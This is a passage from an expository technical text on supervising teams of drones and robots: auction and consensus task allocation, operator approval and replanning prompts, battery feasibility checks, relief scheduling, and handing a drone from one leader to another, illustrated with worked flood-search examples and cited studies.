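Wang and colleagues measured planning time with 80 simulated robots, 30 tasks and 450 smaller subtasks. A central program that considered every robot and task together took 90 seconds on average to make a plan, and up to 144. In 90 seconds, a drone flying at ten metres per second covers 900 metres, so the plan may be out of date before it arrives. HECTOR, which first divides the tasks among teams and leaves the details to each team, took less than half a second.

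A simple rule for assigning tasks plans just as fast as HECTOR but may produce poor plans. A version of HECTOR that gave each team only one task at a time planned in about a third of a second, but its longest response time was 326 seconds, compared with 184 seconds for HECTOR itself.

An auction divides the calculation among the drones. Each drone works out how well it could do each task and sends only a bid. Suppose the bid is ten minus the flying time, so that a higher bid is better:

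| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Drone 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Drone 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

If an auctioneer accepts the highest bid each time, drone 1 gets A, drone 3 gets C and drone 2 is left with B, which is the 13-minute plan again.

An auction with prices can find the 10-minute plan. Drones 1 and 2 both bid for A, so the auctioneer raises its price. A is worth only two points more than B to drone 1, so drone 1 moves to B once A costs more than two. A is worth five points more than B to drone 2, so drone 2 keeps bidding and wins. The rising price signals to drone 1 that A is worth more to another drone, although neither drone has seen the other's flying times.

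### Agreeing without an auctioneer

Both kinds of auction still need an auctioneer that every drone can reach. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) removed it in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, which introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm. A bundle is the list of tasks that one drone has claimed, in the order in which it claimed them. The algorithm works like this:

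1. Each drone builds its bundle one task at a time. It adds the task that would improve its score most, given the tasks already in the bundle, but only if its bid is higher than any other bid it knows of.
2. Each drone sends its neighbours a record of the highest known bid for each task, which drone made it, and how recent its information about the other drones is.
3. Each drone compares the records it receives with its own. The higher bid wins, and newer information replaces older information about the same drone.
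4. A drone that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards.
5. The drones repeat these steps until nobody's record changes.

The fourth step is necessary because the later bids depended on the earlier tasks. Suppose drone 1 claimed the rooftop and then a car park next to it. Its bid for the car park was high because it would already be next door. If the drone loses the rooftop, that bid is no longer realistic, and the drone has to calculate a new one.

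With one task per drone, the example takes two rounds. At first, drones 1 and 2 both claim A, with bids of 8 and 7, while drone 3 claims C with a bid of 7. After they exchange records, drone 2 drops A. Its bid of 1 for C can't beat drone 3's 7, so it claims B with a bid of 2, and all three drones' records now agree.

The result is again the 13-minute plan, because under normal conditions the algorithm gives the same result as accepting the best bid first. Choi, Brunet and How proved that the total score will be at least half of the best possible one if the drones have the same information and claiming one task never makes another more valuable. In the example, the plan scores 17 out of a possible 20, but the drones can produce it without a central computer.

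Drones often have different information, which can affect the algorithm in two ways. First, bids can fail to arrive. If a ridge blocks the radio between drone 2 and the others, drones 1 and 2 both keep their claims to A and fly there, and nobody goes to B. When drone 2 comes back into range, the drones compare bids and drone 2 leaves for B, but the team has lost several minutes.

The drones may also have conflicting information. Suppose drone 1 has to fly around a fallen power line, so that A is six minutes away, but its map doesn't show the line. It still bids 8 for A, and all three drones agree that it should go there. With the right map it would have bid 4, and drone 2 would have won. The algorithm requires the drones to agree only on the bids, not on the maps used to calculate them. They can therefore avoid claiming the same task without first sharing everything they know, but a wrong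 map can still lead them to agree on a poor plan.

Even short delays can change which robots pursue which targets. Wang and colleagues tested a part of HECTOR in which robots chase moving targets and form groups by exchanging messages. Random delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds changed the assignments and lengthened the task by about a third, from 31.0 to 41.2 seconds, though Wang and colleagues describe the increase as slight.

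Spreading the planning across the vehicles also has practical benefits. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, note that planning continues if one computer fails and that each additional vehicle adds computing power. The vehicles can also carry on with their plan when they lose contact with the operator, so it is important to settle beforehand which changes they may make on their own.

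### Approval, veto and full delegation

The choice between approval, veto and full delegation, which the first section described for single actions, also applies to whole plans. Each arrangement has drawbacks, as the half-minute swap shows.

If the commander has to approve the swap, the drones follow the old plan in the meantime. Suppose the commander takes 20 seconds to compare the plans, and neither drone gets any closer to its new task in that time. The two drones together lose 40 seconds, more than the 30 seconds the swap would have saved, so requiring approval for such small changes makes little sense.

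A ten-second veto period reduces the delay, but the commander has to notice the proposal and understand it in that time.

Under full delegation, the drones swap immediately. The commander loses no time but may see two drones on the map going the wrong way for no obvious reason. The switching threshold matters most here because nobody checks whether a change is worthwhile.

A commander can approve some changes and leave others to the agents. In OPS-USERS, a simulator used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the operator approves a list of tasks, and the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves. Clare and colleagues call the list the strategic plan and the individual assignments the tactical plan. The vehicles can swap tasks on their own, but dropping a task from the list requires the operator's approval.

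This division suits the flood search. If drones 1 and 2 swap the rooftop and the farm, both families still get a visit. But dropping the farm to save battery power may leave one family waiting, so the commander should make that decision.

A related experiment supports leaving precise, rapid calculation to the software. In *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012), people guided a similar decentralised planner, and their help did not significantly improve performance on tasks that required such calculation. People contribute more when they have information the software lacks.

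HARIS, a web-based simulator of drone swarms, puts this idea into practice. In the search and rescue task presented in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), the drones divide possible casualties among themselves to keep total energy use low. The operator can reassign a drone by hand or add preferences that the software treats as constraints. But the operator's main job is to look at pictures that become sharper as each drone approaches its target. If the operator recognises early that a target is not a casualty, the drone can skip the rest of the trip and take on another task.

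The paper shows less than its title suggests. The researchers ran the scenario without human help for a baseline score and expected human-swarm teams to beat it, but they report no results from participants. Their expectation is plausible, since a person who recognises an empty roof from 200 metres away saves flying time. It is still unknown how much time people would save, or how often they would mistakenly dismiss a real casualty.

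### How often should the software ask?

When the commander has to approve plans, designers must decide how often to present them. If comparing two plans takes ten seconds, a request every 30 seconds takes up a third of the commander's time, and one every 120 seconds a twelfth.

Two OPS-USERS experiments tested this directly. One operator used several different uncrewed vehicles to search for targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. When the software had a plan it rated better than the current one, a button turned green and a sound played. The operator could then open a screen that compared the plans and accept the new one, reject it or try to change it. The operator could also open this screen at any time.

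Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and worse results. Their first experiment prompted participants to replan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. About 35% of the participants said the planner frustrated them, and at least a third ignored the intervals.

Operators who followed the prompts performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them. This doesn't prove that operators should trust the software, because people with video game experience were more likely to follow the prompts and may simply have been better at this kind of task. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the findings matter for choosing personnel as well as for training them.

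In the second experiment, Clare and colleagues let operators change how often they were prompted. The 29 participants were aged 18 to 31 and had all used the simulator before. Each completed three 15-minute sessions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could change the interval to anything from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off.

They used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions. The starting value still had a strong influence on where they left it.

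| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median of the average interval in each session |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds |

The medians exclude ten sessions in which the operator turned the prompts off at some point. Operators who changed the interval tended to slow down the fast prompts and speed up the slow ones, which suggests that 30 seconds was too short for many of them and 120 too long. Clare and colleagues suspect that boredom made the longer wait hard to tolerate.

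In sessions that began with prompts every 30 seconds, operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the smallest share of the time. They destroyed the largest number of hostile targets in sessions that began with prompts every 45 seconds. The area they searched did not differ significantly between starting intervals.

The reason for these differences is less clear. The starting interval did not significantly affect how often, on average, operators opened the comparison screen, how busy they were, or how they rated their own workload. If fast prompts hurt performance by causing too much replanning or work, those measures should have changed too. The prompts may have distracted operators even when they didn't respond, but the study did not measure that.

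The result also warrants some caution because the main test treated the 87 sessions as independent, although 29 people each completed three. Clare and colleagues considered the three scenarios similar in difficulty, but if each interval was always paired with the same scenario, an easier scenario could explain part of the result.

Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial helped operators regulate their own workload, because workload varied with the starting interval in the first experiment but not in the second, when operators had the dial. That interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on comparing two separate experiments. A stronger test would have given some participants a dial and others fixed prompts in the same study.

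An earlier conference paper, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. The best rate of replanning therefore depends partly on the mission. A flood search that needs to keep watching people it has already found may need fewer changes of plan than one that is still looking for people.

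A designer testing a similar task could reasonably start with 45 seconds, but that figure isn't a general rule. There is better evidence that many people keep the setting they are given, so even an adjustable prompt needs a carefully chosen default.

### What HECTOR lets the commander check and change

HECTOR goes further than OPS-USERS in what it lets a person change during a mission. Wang and colleagues built it for a single operator who supervises dozens of robots with different abilities. The operator can make four kinds of request:

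- Add a mission by voice, text or template, such as a new delivery of medicine.
- Cancel a mission that the robots have not finished.
- Change a mission's deadline or priority.
- Assign particular robots to a mission.

The software turns each new mission into a logical formula that sets the order of its tasks. In the main test, robots had to make a delivery and then survey an area, and they could not start capturing moving targets until the survey was complete.

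HECTOR then divides the tasks among teams, describing each team only by how many robots it needs with each ability. Next it chooses the specific robots and can add spares in case of failures or extra work. The members of each team then divide the subtasks among themselves. If a robot fails, its team can often adjust without changing the other teams' plans.

Replanning can start when more than half of the planned tasks are complete, when the operator requests it, or when a team can't do its task. The operator sees the robots and their routes on a map, the order of the tasks, and a timeline for every team and robot.

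It is less clear whether the operator approves the plans. In their note to practitioners, Wang and colleagues say the operator can approve the teams and their tasks. But in their detailed description, new plans go straight to the teams while the display updates. This looks more like full delegation, with the operator able to correct the result afterwards.

When requests conflict, the system stops and prompts the operator to choose between them. During the main simulation, the operator raised the priority of task 30 but also assigned ten robots of one type to task 27, which left too few of that type for task 30. The software displayed the conflict, and the operator chose task 30. This is a good use of the commander's attention because the software can detect the shortage but can't determine which task matters more.

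Wang and colleagues say that cancelling a task, like issuing a new plan, does not interrupt work already under way. This prevents a robot from abandoning a delivery halfway, but a commander who sees a drone heading for a helicopter needs it to stop at once. A system like this therefore needs a separate emergency command, such as the one in OFFSET that let the commander point at a vehicle and order it to stop or return.

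The main simulation had 80 robots, which completed 32 tasks and 482 subtasks in 180 seconds. The software replanned 12 times, taking less than a second each time. In larger tests, with up to 170 robots and random robot failures, the robots still completed every task but took much longer. With 170 robots and 100 tasks, the response time was 923 seconds at a 5% failure rate and 1,120 seconds at 10%.

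Wang and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation with 12 drones and 10 disaster-relief tasks. They report 50 subtasks in one part of the paper and 36 in another, and give the number of new plans as both four and ten.

In the comparison with other methods, one version of HECTOR planned every known task at once. Its slowest plan took 416 seconds to calculate, but its longest mission response time was 182 seconds. Both figures can be correct only if the simulation did not count all the planning time as part of the mission. The comparison is therefore better evidence that HECTOR plans quickly than that its real-world missions would finish faster by exactly the margins in the paper.

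Wang and colleagues call these simulations "human-in-the-loop", and an operator did make requests during them. But they report no study with participants and did not measure workload, mistakes or how well the operator understood the plans. The 12 new plans in 180 seconds amount to one every 15 seconds, twice as often as the fastest prompts in OPS-USERS, where operators had far fewer vehicles to follow.

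## How do fuel and battery limits restrict reassignment?

The assignment examples were based on flying times and left out battery charge. A drone can take on a new task only if it has enough charge to get there, do the work and fly home with some to spare, and the nearest drone often doesn't have enough. The commander also has limited time to decide, because a drone in the air uses charge while it waits for a decision.

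### The energy test

A new task is feasible if:

charge now ≥ rate of use × (flight to the task + task + flight home) + reserve

The energy reserve is the charge that must remain when the drone gets home. It covers unplanned problems, such as a blocked landing place. The same test applies to an aircraft with an engine, using litres of fuel instead of charge.

Suppose the commander wants six minutes of video of a damaged bridge that is a seven-minute flight from the base. Every drone uses 3% of its charge per minute and keeps 15% in reserve.

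| | Drone 6 (nearer) | Drone 8 (farther) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge now | 60% | 80% |
| Flight to the bridge | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Task | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Flight home | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Charge for the whole trip | 54% | 60% |
| Reserve | 15% | 15% |
| Total needed | 69% | 75% |
| Result | 9% short | 5% to spare |

Drone 6 is two minutes closer, but it could do only half the job because the missing 9% equals three minutes of flying. If the commander only needs to know whether the bridge is still standing, three minutes of video from drone 6 may be better than six from drone 8.

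Drone 8 also has a point of no return, when it has just enough charge to fly home and land with its reserve. At the bridge, it reaches that point at 7 × 3 + 15 = 36% charge. It arrives with 59% and should finish the work with 41%. If the work takes longer than expected, it must leave when its charge reaches 36%.

The point of no return depends on the distance from home. A drone two minutes away can keep working until its battery falls to 21%, while one ten minutes away must leave at 45%. Flying away from the base uses up the margin twice as fast as circling, because each minute outwards uses 3% of the battery and the flight home then needs another 3%. A commander who sends drone 8 one minute farther out therefore gives up two minutes of video.

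Fuel and battery limits mostly affect aircraft. In the OFFSET exercise, the ground robots' batteries lasted through the longest shifts, but the aircraft could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes (Brown and Adams, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*).

### Approval uses up charge

Drone 8 can circle for 1 minute 40 seconds on the spare 5% of its charge. If the commander takes two minutes to approve the software's plan, the drone's charge falls to 74%, below the 75% it needs, and the plan is no longer feasible.

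The software can prevent this by adding the commander's usual decision time to the test. With two minutes for approval, drone 8 would need 3 × (2 + 20) + 15 = 81%, so the software would look for another drone or propose a shorter task.

Alternatively, drone 8 could fly towards the bridge while the commander decides, so that it spends the two minutes travelling. If the commander then says no, the drone has wasted charge and left its old task unattended. Leaving early makes more sense for a drone that has just finished a task than for one that is watching people on a roof.

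### Why a drone at the base may not be spare

Some tasks need a drone in place all the time. Suppose the commander wants constant video of an embankment that might burst. The embankment is seven minutes from the base, and changing a battery takes five minutes.

A full battery has 85% above the reserve, enough for 28 minutes 20 seconds of flying. The trip there and back takes 14 minutes, which leaves 14 minutes 20 seconds at the embankment. With the battery change, each drone's full cycle takes 33 minutes 20 seconds. The number of drones needed is the length of the cycle divided by the time on watch:

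33 min 20 s ÷ 14 min 20 s ≈ 2.3

The commander therefore needs three drones. Since three is more than 2.3, each drone spends 9 minutes 40 seconds of every cycle idle at the base with a fresh battery.

That drone looks available, and the second leader may well ask to borrow it. If it leaves for good, the other two will leave the embankment unwatched for 4 minutes 40 seconds of every 33 minutes 20 seconds. The commander could use the idle drone for a short task, but it would need another battery change before its next watch. Allowing for that change, it could fly for only 4 minutes 40 seconds, so even the damaged bridge is too far away.

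Sharing drones between posts saves aircraft but reduces this slack. Three posts like the embankment need 6.98 drones, so seven could cover all three in rotation, instead of nine with three assigned to each post. But the rotation would have almost no spare time, so losing one drone or taking a few minutes longer to change a battery would soon leave a post uncovered.

Moving the base closer to the embankment would help more than changing batteries faster. *UAVs as Mobile Infrastructure* (2018) describes a prototype station whose robotic arm replaces a drone's battery within 60 seconds. With that station, the embankment would still need 2.05 drones, so the commander would still have to provide three. With the base within four minutes of the embankment, the requirement would fall to 1.6, so two drones would be enough even if each battery change took five minutes.

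Charging a battery inside the drone is much worse. As *A Survey on Energy Optimization Techniques in UAV-Based Cellular Networks* (2022) explains, the number of backup aircraft depends on travel time and recharging time. If charging took an hour, the embankment would need seven drones.

A commander under pressure may want to take a drone off the charger early. With 80% charge, it could stay at the embankment for 7 minutes 40 seconds, about half as long as with a full battery. Batteries charge more slowly as they fill, so the last 20% can take disproportionately long. Whether to wait depends on how soon the drone at the embankment has to leave.

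### Hard limits and energy costs

Allocation software can treat energy as a hard limit, as a factor in scoring assignments, or as both. With a hard limit, the software rejects every assignment that would exceed it. With scoring, it gives higher scores to assignments that use less energy but doesn't necessarily reject any.

The trip to the bridge would take 54% of drone 6's charge and 60% of drone 8's, so software that only minimised energy use would choose drone 6, which can't get home with its reserve intact. The software should first exclude any drone that can't meet that limit, then rank the rest by measures such as energy use. It could also penalise small margins, so that it doesn't pick a drone with 2% to spare when another has 20%.

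A hard limit may be too strict in an emergency. Drone 6 could film the bridge for the full six minutes and land with 6% of its charge. That would be a bad risk for video of a bridge but perhaps a reasonable one to help a person in the water. A commander should be able to take that risk after seeing the predicted charge, but the software should never use the reserve on its own to make a plan work.

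The energy test also has to continue after a drone accepts a task. *Architecture for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles based Autonomous Precision Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes farm drones that compare their battery level with the rest of their route and the distance to a battery station. If a drone is unlikely to finish, it tells the ground station and passes the mission to the nearest drone, or saves it for its own next flight. As the bridge example shows, the nearest drone may not have enough charge either, so the ground station should test it before the transfer.

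Recharging can disrupt a robot's later trips as well as the task it has to leave. *A segment anchoring-based balancing algorithm for agricultural multi-robot task allocation* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to schedule electric harvesting robots that have limited carrying capacity and must sometimes recharge. The algorithm tries to keep both total working time and transport costs low. Recharging in the middle of the plan also resets a robot's load at a point the schedule did not provide for. Later trips then start with a different load than planned, so the software has to consider loads and batteries together.

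Other recent research doesn't assume that a team can settle into fixed positions. In *Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025), robots spread out to cover an area but keep moving between it and a charging zone so that their batteries don't run out. The model assumes that the charging zone can serve several robots at once. In the flood search, however, one person may be changing all the batteries. If two drones land together, the second has to wait an extra five minutes, which uses up more than half of its slack in the embankment rotation.

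Researchers are also designing task auctions and schedules that account for energy. *Auction-Based Task Allocation with Energy-Conscientious Trajectory Optimization for AMR Fleets* (2026) combines an auction with energy-saving routes for mobile robots, and *Modeling and Optimizing the Provisioning of Exhaustible Capabilities for Simultaneous Task Allocation* (2026) covers robot abilities that run out with use. In a changing team, a drone's ability to help depends on what it has already done, so two identical drones are not interchangeable if one has just taken off and the other has been flying for 20 minutes.

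### Planned relief and battery swaps

The OFFSET team used an automatic method by Diehl and Adams (2022) to replace aircraft that were low on battery. Brown and Adams describe how it treats two kinds of task.

- If somebody has to be there all the time, the aircraft asks for a replacement and stays until the replacement arrives.
- If the task can wait, the aircraft gives it back to the dispatcher and flies home. The dispatcher then launches another aircraft to continue the work.

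Despite the name, the aircraft swap tasks and not batteries.

When the task can wait, the replacement drone can simply take off as the first one leaves. If a drone leaves the embankment at 36% battery, for example, the embankment is unwatched for the seven minutes its replacement takes to arrive.

Staying until relief arrives avoids the gap only if the drone requests relief early enough. If it does so at 36% charge, the replacement takes seven minutes to get there, and by then the first drone has 15% left. The flight home takes 21%, so it will run out of charge on the way. To get home with its reserve, it has to request relief at 36 + 21 = 57%. Since it arrived at the embankment with 79%, it must do this after 7 minutes 20 seconds, about halfway through its watch.

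The replacement may also be late. OFFSET aircraft had a separate safety rule that sent them home automatically when the battery reached a set level. If no replacement has arrived by then, this rule conflicts with staying on task, so designers need to decide in advance which takes priority. For a drone that only films an embankment, the return rule should come first because a gap in the video is better than a crash.

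In analysing their method, Diehl and Adams found that the 3DR Solo had the shortest average battery life of any aircraft in the swarm, at under 20 minutes. Brown and Adams used this figure to set their own simulations to run for 20 minutes after the last launch. An aircraft with so little flying time would spend much of it travelling if its task were several minutes away, so the software would have to arrange a replacement almost as soon as the aircraft took off.

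Automatic relief reduces the commander's work, but it still requires a spare aircraft. If the commander has lent out the third embankment drone, there may be no replacement ready even when the method requests one at the right time. Each swap also puts another aircraft in the air near the base, and Brown and Adams point out that this can add to the congestion that drained the batteries.

### Staggered launches

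If all twelve drones take off together with full batteries, they will all need to return at about the same time. Staggering the launches spreads out the returns and the battery changes. It also keeps drones from wasting charge by blocking each other after take-off.

In OFFSET, an aircraft that could not find a clear route hovered while its software restarted the search every 10 seconds and reset the whole planning process after 30. It kept trying until it found a route or its battery fell to the level that triggered an automatic return. In the worst case, an aircraft took off, hovered above the launch area and landed without doing any of its task.

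Brown and Adams designed simulations in which 60 aircraft, five for each of 12 buildings, took off all at once or in up to six waves. Aircraft assigned to the farthest buildings went first. They judged that 90 seconds between waves was usually enough for one wave to start moving away before the next took off. Longer intervals might cause new congestion, because the first aircraft could be returning while later ones were still launching.

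With six waves, the last aircraft leave seven and a half minutes after the first. That delay is acceptable for a planned survey but could be too long for an urgent reassignment, so a commander may want to keep one drone out of the waves and ready to go. Waves can also delay the relief of a drone on watch. If a replacement for the drone at the embankment just misses a wave and waits 90 seconds for the next, the drone on watch needs another 4.5% of charge.

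Waiting on the ground uses far less charge than waiting in the air. Brown and Adams suggest that the dispatcher could give each aircraft a random delay just before take-off, but they had not tested this.

### Margins for wind and other errors

A headwind can make a feasible plan fail. Suppose drone 8 flies at ten metres per second in still air and needs seven minutes to return to base from the bridge, 4.2 kilometres away. A headwind of three metres per second cuts its ground speed to seven metres per second, so the return flight takes ten minutes and uses an extra 9% of its battery capacity. Drone 8 had 5% to spare, so it would land with 11%, below its reserve.

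A tailwind on the way out doesn't make up for a headwind on the way back. Between the base and the bridge, the tailwind would save about 1 minute 40 seconds, while the headwind adds three minutes.

The software should account for forecast wind when it calculates flying times. Otherwise that wind uses up part of the reserve, which should be kept for unexpected events.

The rate of 3% per minute is also only an average. Brown and Adams note that hovering uses more power than flying from place to place. If drone 8 uses 4% per minute while hovering at the bridge, the six-minute task takes 24% of its battery instead of 18%. The total rises to 81%, and the plan fails even if the commander approves it at once.

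Batteries of the same type also differ. The OFFSET team had hundreds, varying in age and use, and did not try to model each one. Its simulator assumed that charge fell at a steady rate. That was good enough for studying congestion, but a commander with 5% to spare needs a better estimate or a larger reserve.

Brown and Adams warn that a larger reserve would cut the time aircraft spend on their tasks. In the embankment example, raising the reserve from 15% to 30% would increase the number of drones needed from 2.3 to just over three, so the commander would have to provide four.

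### When several drones need new routes at once

A sudden airspace closure makes replanning hard because several drones may need new routes within minutes, and every detour uses charge that the original plan did not allow for. NASA studied such closures in two drone delivery projects, with one operator in charge of several small aircraft.

In *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations* (2021), Smith, Sadler and colleagues showed ten experienced pilots slides about an operator with nine food-delivery drones in San Diego. One scenario had a battery failure, another had a closure that affected four drones, and a third combined the two. The operator could send a drone home, give it a new route or change points along its existing one. When the battery failed, the drone switched automatically to a backup.

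The pilots thought a closure was the most likely problem, but that a battery failure was more dangerous because the drone could fall on someone. Eight of the ten gave the combined scenario the highest urgency rating. Most wanted the automation to do most of the flying while the operator supervised.

The pilots rated the workload as reasonable, but this is weak evidence about the workload in a real emergency. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots went through the slides at a leisurely pace and never controlled the drones. The pilots' estimates of how many drones one person could manage ranged from 5 to 20, with an average of 13.

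The second project tested people while they did the work. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) simulated unplanned closures that forced several drones to change course at once. They varied how many drones each closure affected and whether the pilots had automated support or worked out the new routes by hand. Terrain was also an obstacle in some cases. Because of the pandemic, the pilots took part remotely and told a researcher in the laboratory which commands to enter.

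With automated support, the pilots responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported a significantly lower workload. But automation did not significantly affect how often the drones stayed out of the closed area, since the pilots nearly always kept them out in every condition.

The benefit was therefore in time and effort. This still matters for a drone with little charge, because a faster response means less waiting and a more efficient route should leave more charge for the flight home. But because the pilots did so well without help, we can't tell from the study whether automation would prevent violations when the work is harder. The spoken commands probably slowed the responses, so the comparison between the two conditions is more useful than the exact times.

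Terrain made rerouting more work. Pilots often had to send the same drone several new routes, which was rarely necessary when moving it sideways was enough. A second attempt could come too late for a drone with 1 minute 40 seconds to spare.

The order in which the commander makes decisions also matters. Suppose four drones need new routes and the commander takes 40 seconds to approve each one. If the drone with 1 minute 40 seconds to spare comes last, its approval arrives after 2 minutes 40 seconds, a minute too late. If it comes first, it still has a minute left after approval. The software should therefore put the request with the least time left at the top of the list.

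Sometimes no order of tasks works because there isn't enough charge or time for all of them. Gupta, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems*, studied people replanning drone routes in this situation. Someone then has to decide which delivery to drop or which limit to relax. In the flood search, the commander should make that decision, for the same reason that the commander should decide whether to drop the farm.

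### What the commander needs to see before approving

A commander can't judge from battery level alone whether a drone can take on a new task. Adams and colleagues describe the OFFSET display, which showed battery level as a coloured bar on each vehicle's icon. On such a display, drone 6's 60% charge would look sufficient, and nothing would warn the commander that it can't film the bridge and get home with its reserve intact.

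The pilots in Smith and colleagues' study rated the available information lowest. They asked for more about batteries, weather, terrain and nearby aircraft, and for more choices, such as hovering or making an emergency landing. One said, "You can't have too much information," while another wanted to understand the whole display at a glance. A short summary with details on demand could satisfy both.

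Shively and Sadler, in *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, outline an automated assistant that could compare two options, explain a recommendation and answer "what if" questions. It would show alternatives, their predicted outcomes, the reasoning behind them and how confident it is. For drone 8, the summary might look like this:

| What the commander needs to know | Drone 8's trip to the bridge |
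|---|---|
| Predicted charge on landing | 20%, with a reserve of 15% |
| Time left to approve | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| What happens to the old task | No video of the embankment for 7 minutes, until relief arrives |
| Best alternative | Drone 6, for 3 minutes of video instead of 6 |
| Main uncertainty | A headwind of 3 metres per second would leave 11% on landing |
| If the commander does not answer | Drone 8 stays on its old task |

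The time left to approve is probably the most important line because it changes while the commander is reading. When it reaches zero, the software should withdraw the proposal so the commander can't approve a trip that is no longer feasible.

The countdown also has to allow for late reports like those in OFFSET. If drone 8's battery reading is 30 seconds old, the drone has used another 1.5% since then, and the commander has 1 minute 10 seconds left to decide.

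## How is an agent passed from one leader to another?

Reassignment changes a drone's task, while a handover changes its leader. Suppose the commander is busy with a stranded family, and the second leader has time to take over drone 10, which is searching farms in the valley. Passing it across takes eight steps:

1. Request: the commander asks for someone to take drone 10, or the second leader asks for it.
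2. Choice of receiver: the commander or the software picks a leader who has time, a clear radio signal and some knowledge of the valley.
3. Briefing: the second leader learns where drone 10 is, what it is doing, how much charge it has and whether anything is wrong with it.
4. Matching of settings: the second leader's control station loads the map, height limits, radio channel and return point that the drone is using.
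5. Acceptance: the second leader agrees to take the drone, or refuses.
6. Transfer: drone 10 stops taking orders from the commander and starts taking them from the second leader.
7. Confirmation: drone 10 reports its new leader to both bases, and the second leader tests the connection with a harmless order, such as switching on a light.
8. Release: the commander stops watching drone 10, and the commander's screen shows it as someone else's.

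The commander keeps drone 10 until the sixth step, so a refusal or an unanswered request changes nothing.

Software can do much of the briefing. The experts in Wolter and Davikoff's study of large cargo aircraft wanted it to fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, height, speed, air traffic clearances, faults and nearby traffic. The pilots among them wanted to check every item, but expected this to take less work than typing them in. They also suggested that pilots keep running notes during a flight. In the flood search, the software could fill in drone 10's charge, but only the commander's notes would show that a neighbour has reported the next farm empty.

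The settings can matter as much as the briefing. Suppose drone 10 has 42% charge and is seven minutes from the western base. Its point of no return is 36%, so it can keep searching for another two minutes. If the second leader's station sets the eastern base, ten minutes away, as home, the point of no return rises to 45%. The drone is already below that and would land with 12%, less than its 15% reserve. The leaders therefore have to agree before the transfer on which base the drone will return to.

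The allocation software should also not change drone 10's task during the handover. If it sends the drone to another farm between the briefing and the acceptance, the second leader takes over a drone that is no longer doing what the briefing described.

### One leader at a time

Exactly one leader may command an agent at any moment. Other people may watch the agent or ask for it, but they can't give it orders. This rule is hard to keep if the old leader's release and the new leader's acceptance are separate actions, because the agent briefly has no leader if the release comes first and two leaders if the acceptance does.

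If the commander releases drone 10 first and the second leader takes 25 seconds to accept it, nobody is in charge of the drone for 25 seconds. At ten metres per second, it flies 250 metres in that time, and nobody can tell it to stop if a rescue helicopter appears.

If the second leader accepts a drone 25 seconds before the commander releases it, both can give it orders during that time. The second leader may send the drone down to 30 metres to look at a barn while the commander, who has noticed a power line, sends it up to 60. The drone follows whichever order arrives last, and each leader may think the drone is faulty.

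For a drone that can fly safely on its own, a short gap with no leader is usually less risky than an overlap with two. During the gap, the drone continues with a plan that somebody has already checked, whereas two leaders can give orders that are sensible separately but dangerous in combination. But the gap is worse for a drone with a failing motor, which may need help at any moment.

A better design avoids both problems by having the drone make the switch. Drone 10 stores its leader's name and replaces that name in a single operation once the second leader has accepted. It obeys only the commander before the switch and only the second leader afterwards.

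People can still be wrong about who is in charge. If the drone's confirmation gets lost on the way to the western base, the commander's screen will still show drone 10 as under the commander's control. The commander should then ask the drone or the second leader before sending any more orders. If the link stays broken, the drone needs instructions loaded before take-off.

Late orders are another problem. Suppose the commander passes drone 10 to the second leader and gets it back ten minutes later. A faulty relay then delivers an order that the commander sent before the first handover. The order comes from the drone's current leader, so checking the sender isn't enough to reject it. The software can solve this by numbering the handovers and attaching the current number to every order, so that the drone ignores any order with an old number.

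The one-leader rule still allows two people to watch the same aircraft. Some of Wolter and Davikoff's experts proposed that the incoming pilot watch a flight for a while before taking control, and that the outgoing pilot keep watching afterwards. The group did not widely agree, because this might reduce the number of aircraft each pilot could manage. If each pilot watched each drone for two extra minutes, handing over twelve drones one at a time would take 48 extra minutes of the two pilots' combined time. That seems too much for a routine shift change, but it could be worthwhile for a single drone with a fault.

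### Control of the aircraft and control of the camera

The second leader may not need all of drone 10. Someone who only wants a better view of a barn could take over the camera and leave the flying to the commander. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that helps one country's control stations work with another's uncrewed aircraft, separates these kinds of control. NATO (2012) dated the third edition 9 November of that year, and NATO (2017) later issued a newer one. In a draft of the third edition, NATO defines five levels:

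| Level | What the control station can do | If the second leader's station has this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | It gets drone 10's pictures through the commander's base |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft | It picks up the pictures with its own antenna |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera | The second leader can point the camera |
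| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | The second leader can decide where the drone flies |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | The second leader can land the drone |

The levels are independent, so a higher level does not include the lower ones. A station with only level 4 can fly the aircraft but cannot point its camera, and a leader who wants to do both needs levels 3 and 4. An agreement can also limit levels 3 to 5 to monitoring only. If an aircraft carries several payloads, different stations can have different rights to each.

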